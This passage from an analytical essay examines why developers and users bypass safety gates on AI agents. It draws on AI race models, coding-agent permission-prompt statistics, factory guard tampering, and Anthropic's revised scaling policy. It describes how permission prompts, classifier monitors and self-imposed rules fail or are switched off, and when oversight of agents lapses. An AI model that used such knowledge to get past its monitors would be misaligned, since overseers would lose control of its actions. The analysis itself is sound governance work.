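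*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later challenged this result, showing that public information is more dangerous than private information only if a tiny lead nearly guarantees victory. When luck matters more, publishing capabilities can reduce the danger, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race then becomes more dangerous, partly because each team relies on the others' precautions.

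*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hurts every firm equally. That may fit a runaway superintelligence, but not an agent that sends one customer's money to the wrong account. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only the developer that skipped precautions suffers the setback. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out and refuse the unsafe product. These versions are closer to the break-even example, in which the firm is liable for the harm.

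Theorists disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster is enough to stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), this fear has no effect, however large the disaster, because the disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally and so cancels out when a player compares the two positions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that self-interest can favour a pause if countries regard catastrophe as worse than losing.

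*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and continually adjust their speed. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, both hold back to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels, either pattern can be stable. Openness about capabilities makes restraint easier to sustain in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

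An experiment suggests that people pay more attention to their rival than to the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game where an unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps and a safe move 1 step. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players chose the unsafe move about as often when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60. They chose it more often if their opponent had just done so, and falling behind also tended to encourage it. The researchers had planned to test the effect of risk and looked for the effects of the opponent's move and of falling behind only afterwards, so those two findings need a new test.

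None of these models includes a verifier. They treat safety as a level that a developer chooses, and using a verifier to block some of an agent's actions would be only one part of that choice.

### Permission prompts

Coding agents provide the best data on what users actually do. Many of these agents ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, so the person who answers acts as the verifier.

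Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules were very broad, such as permission to run any Python program, which can do almost anything. At some point, 62 per cent of users had turned the prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

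A high approval rate could mean that most requests are harmless, so Anthropic also ran a test. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent asked them to approve, which suggests that people can pay attention when a question seems worth reading.

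Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make developers review an agent's actions much more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70 per cent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 per cent among those who didn't. Developers of safety-critical systems reported more approvals without close review than other developers did for six of seven types of action. The sample is not representative, and the answers are the developers' own estimates.

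*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, not growing trust.

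Fatigue would not affect a proof checker, which applies the same check to the thousandth request as to the first. The figures are more relevant to a gate that refers a request to a person whenever it finds no proof. If this happens often, people will probably start approving requests without reading them, and unproven actions will get past the verifier. The figures also show that many users will widen rules or turn off a safeguard that keeps interrupting them, and they could do the same to a formal gate that often rejects safe actions.

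### Safety guards on factory machines

Factories have a longer record of the same behaviour. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes a study that surveyed about 1,000 safety experts. They estimated that people had permanently or temporarily defeated the protective devices on at least 37 per cent of stationary industrial machines, often to simplify or speed up work. Most of the machines in the recorded cases were recent and carried the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European safety rules. In some cases, the supplier explained how to defeat the device and provided the tools.

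Manufacturers and operators in Germany now have a duty to remove incentives for tampering with machine safeguards, according to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), but tampering continues. EUROGIP's *Germany handling of machine safety devices in question* reports a survey from 2020 to 2022 in which safety specialists estimated that more than a quarter of machines were affected. The survey also found more accidents where managers tolerated tampering.

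This is closer to bypassing a verifier than the permission prompts are. A guard that stops a machine when somebody opens a door works automatically, slows work and protects against a rare accident. The worker who removes the guard is often the one who gets hurt, so in the terms of the break-even example, workers bypass the gate even when they bear much of the harm. Liability alone may therefore not prevent bypassing if people underestimate the risk or their managers reward speed. The main difference is that a worker can reach the guard, whereas a company can run an agent's gate on a server that its employees cannot change.

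### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In a 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if its models reached a new level of dangerous capability before the required safeguards were ready. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an interview in which Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

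Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the new policy: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The company kept the safeguards it had already introduced at a reasonable cost and dropped the part of its policy that might have become very expensive, as we would expect from the break-even example.

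Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. They also point out that the old policy already had an escape clause that applied if competitors didn't take equivalent precautions. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, critics call the change a broken promise and say that employees had described the commitment as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies that a new kind of policy was always likely to change a lot.

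The episode only partly resembles bypassing a verifier. The policy governed the development and release of whole models, people judged whether a model met it, and Anthropic did not switch off a working safeguard. The closest of the four forms of bypass is widening the rules, which Anthropic did before the rules had stopped it from doing anything. The episode is better evidence about self-imposed gates. A developer that takes safety seriously may still refuse to accept a disadvantage that its rivals avoid, and it can rewrite a rule that nobody else enforces.

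Anthropic's new policy still commits it to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up, and leaders of several rival companies supported the idea.

### Reasons to keep the gate

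Bypassing a gate doesn't always pay. In the customer-service tests described earlier, well-made rules often raised the number of tasks completed. If the gate in the break-even example raised completion from 70 to 72 per cent, it would cost $0.30 per task instead of $1.50, and a firm that bore at least 15 per cent of the harm would keep it. At 75 per cent, the extra completed tasks would cover the gate's computing costs, and even a firm with no liability would have no reason to remove it.

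Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for permission prompts, is a case in which the safer option was also more convenient. A language-model classifier reviews each action, so there is no formal guarantee of safety. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands from the test in which people caught 13.6 per cent. Business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes for review, although they chose to use it and may differ from other customers. Anthropic also stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier's computing. Auto mode ignores rules that approve almost any command, which prevents one common form of bypass.

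In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The sessions with the most rejections therefore end up relying on user approval, which performed far worse in the company's own test.

Customers can also insist on a gate. Suppose the invented firm earns a profit of $3.00 per task with its gate and bears 20 per cent of the harm without it. Bypassing the gate raises the profit to $4.10 per task, but the firm earns less overall if more than about 27 per cent of its customers leave. There is some sign of such demand among developers. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, they wanted firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects in more than half of their answers.

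A certification rule has a stronger effect, because a firm without a gate could lose every customer in the market. But the German machines already had CE marks when people bypassed their guards. A certificate for the product as sold is weak evidence of how its owner runs it, so a rule for gated agents would have to cover their settings in use.

Parties to a contract who don't trust each other may have the strongest reason to keep a gate, because it restrains the other side. The travel agency in the earlier example might want to bypass the Airlock, but it needs the passport and the fee held there. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that a third party trusted by both sides could run the Airlock. Before signing, both sides use evidence from the computer's hardware to check which software is running. Once the agency has proved that the work is complete, the family cannot withhold the money.

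This arrangement protects only what the two parties put in the contract. If the agent's actions could harm a stranger, neither the family nor the agency has much reason to pay for a clause that prevents it. The firm in the break-even example is also most likely to bypass its gate when the harm would fall on outsiders.

### Who has to enforce each remedy

| Remedy | Who must enforce it | How it can fail |
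|---|---|---|
| Liability | Courts, after an accident | Victims can't trace the harm, or the firm can't pay |
| Insurance discounts for gated agents | Insurers | The insurer can't tell whether the gate stayed on |
| Certification | Regulators | The firm changes the settings after approval |
| Customers' requirements | Customers | Too few of them ask, or they can't check |
| A gate run by a third party | The host | The contract leaves out harm to others |
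| An agreement to slow down | Rival developers or governments | A developer hides its progress |
| A cheaper gate | Nobody | The gate may still cost more than the firm's share of the harm |

Liability can work without anybody inspecting the verifier, and in principle it could also slow a race. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) finds that developers start racing later if each must pay for its own disasters. But liability comes too late for harms that money can't repair, and a catastrophe that destroyed the developer, the courts and the insurers would leave nobody to pay. The largest risks therefore need a remedy that works in advance.

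Insurers, regulators and customers need to know whether the verifier was on and which rules it applied. They could find out from records that the firm can't alter, or from a third party that runs the verifier. Even basic records are uncommon. Only 20 per cent of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

Machine-safety experts recommend first addressing the incentive to bypass guards. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) says people often defeat guards because a machine offers no safe way to set it up or fix a fault. For coding agents, the equivalent is to remove needless interruptions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked for permission 84 per cent less often when it could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits the damage it can do. However, somebody has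 to configure the sandbox correctly, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as a lot of upkeep.

If the gate is cheaper, weaker enforcement can also be enough to keep firms using it. In the break-even example, a firm that pays for 60 per cent of the harm bypasses a gate that costs $1.50 per task. If better rules and faster proofs cut the cost to $1.00, the same firm keeps the gate without any change in the law.
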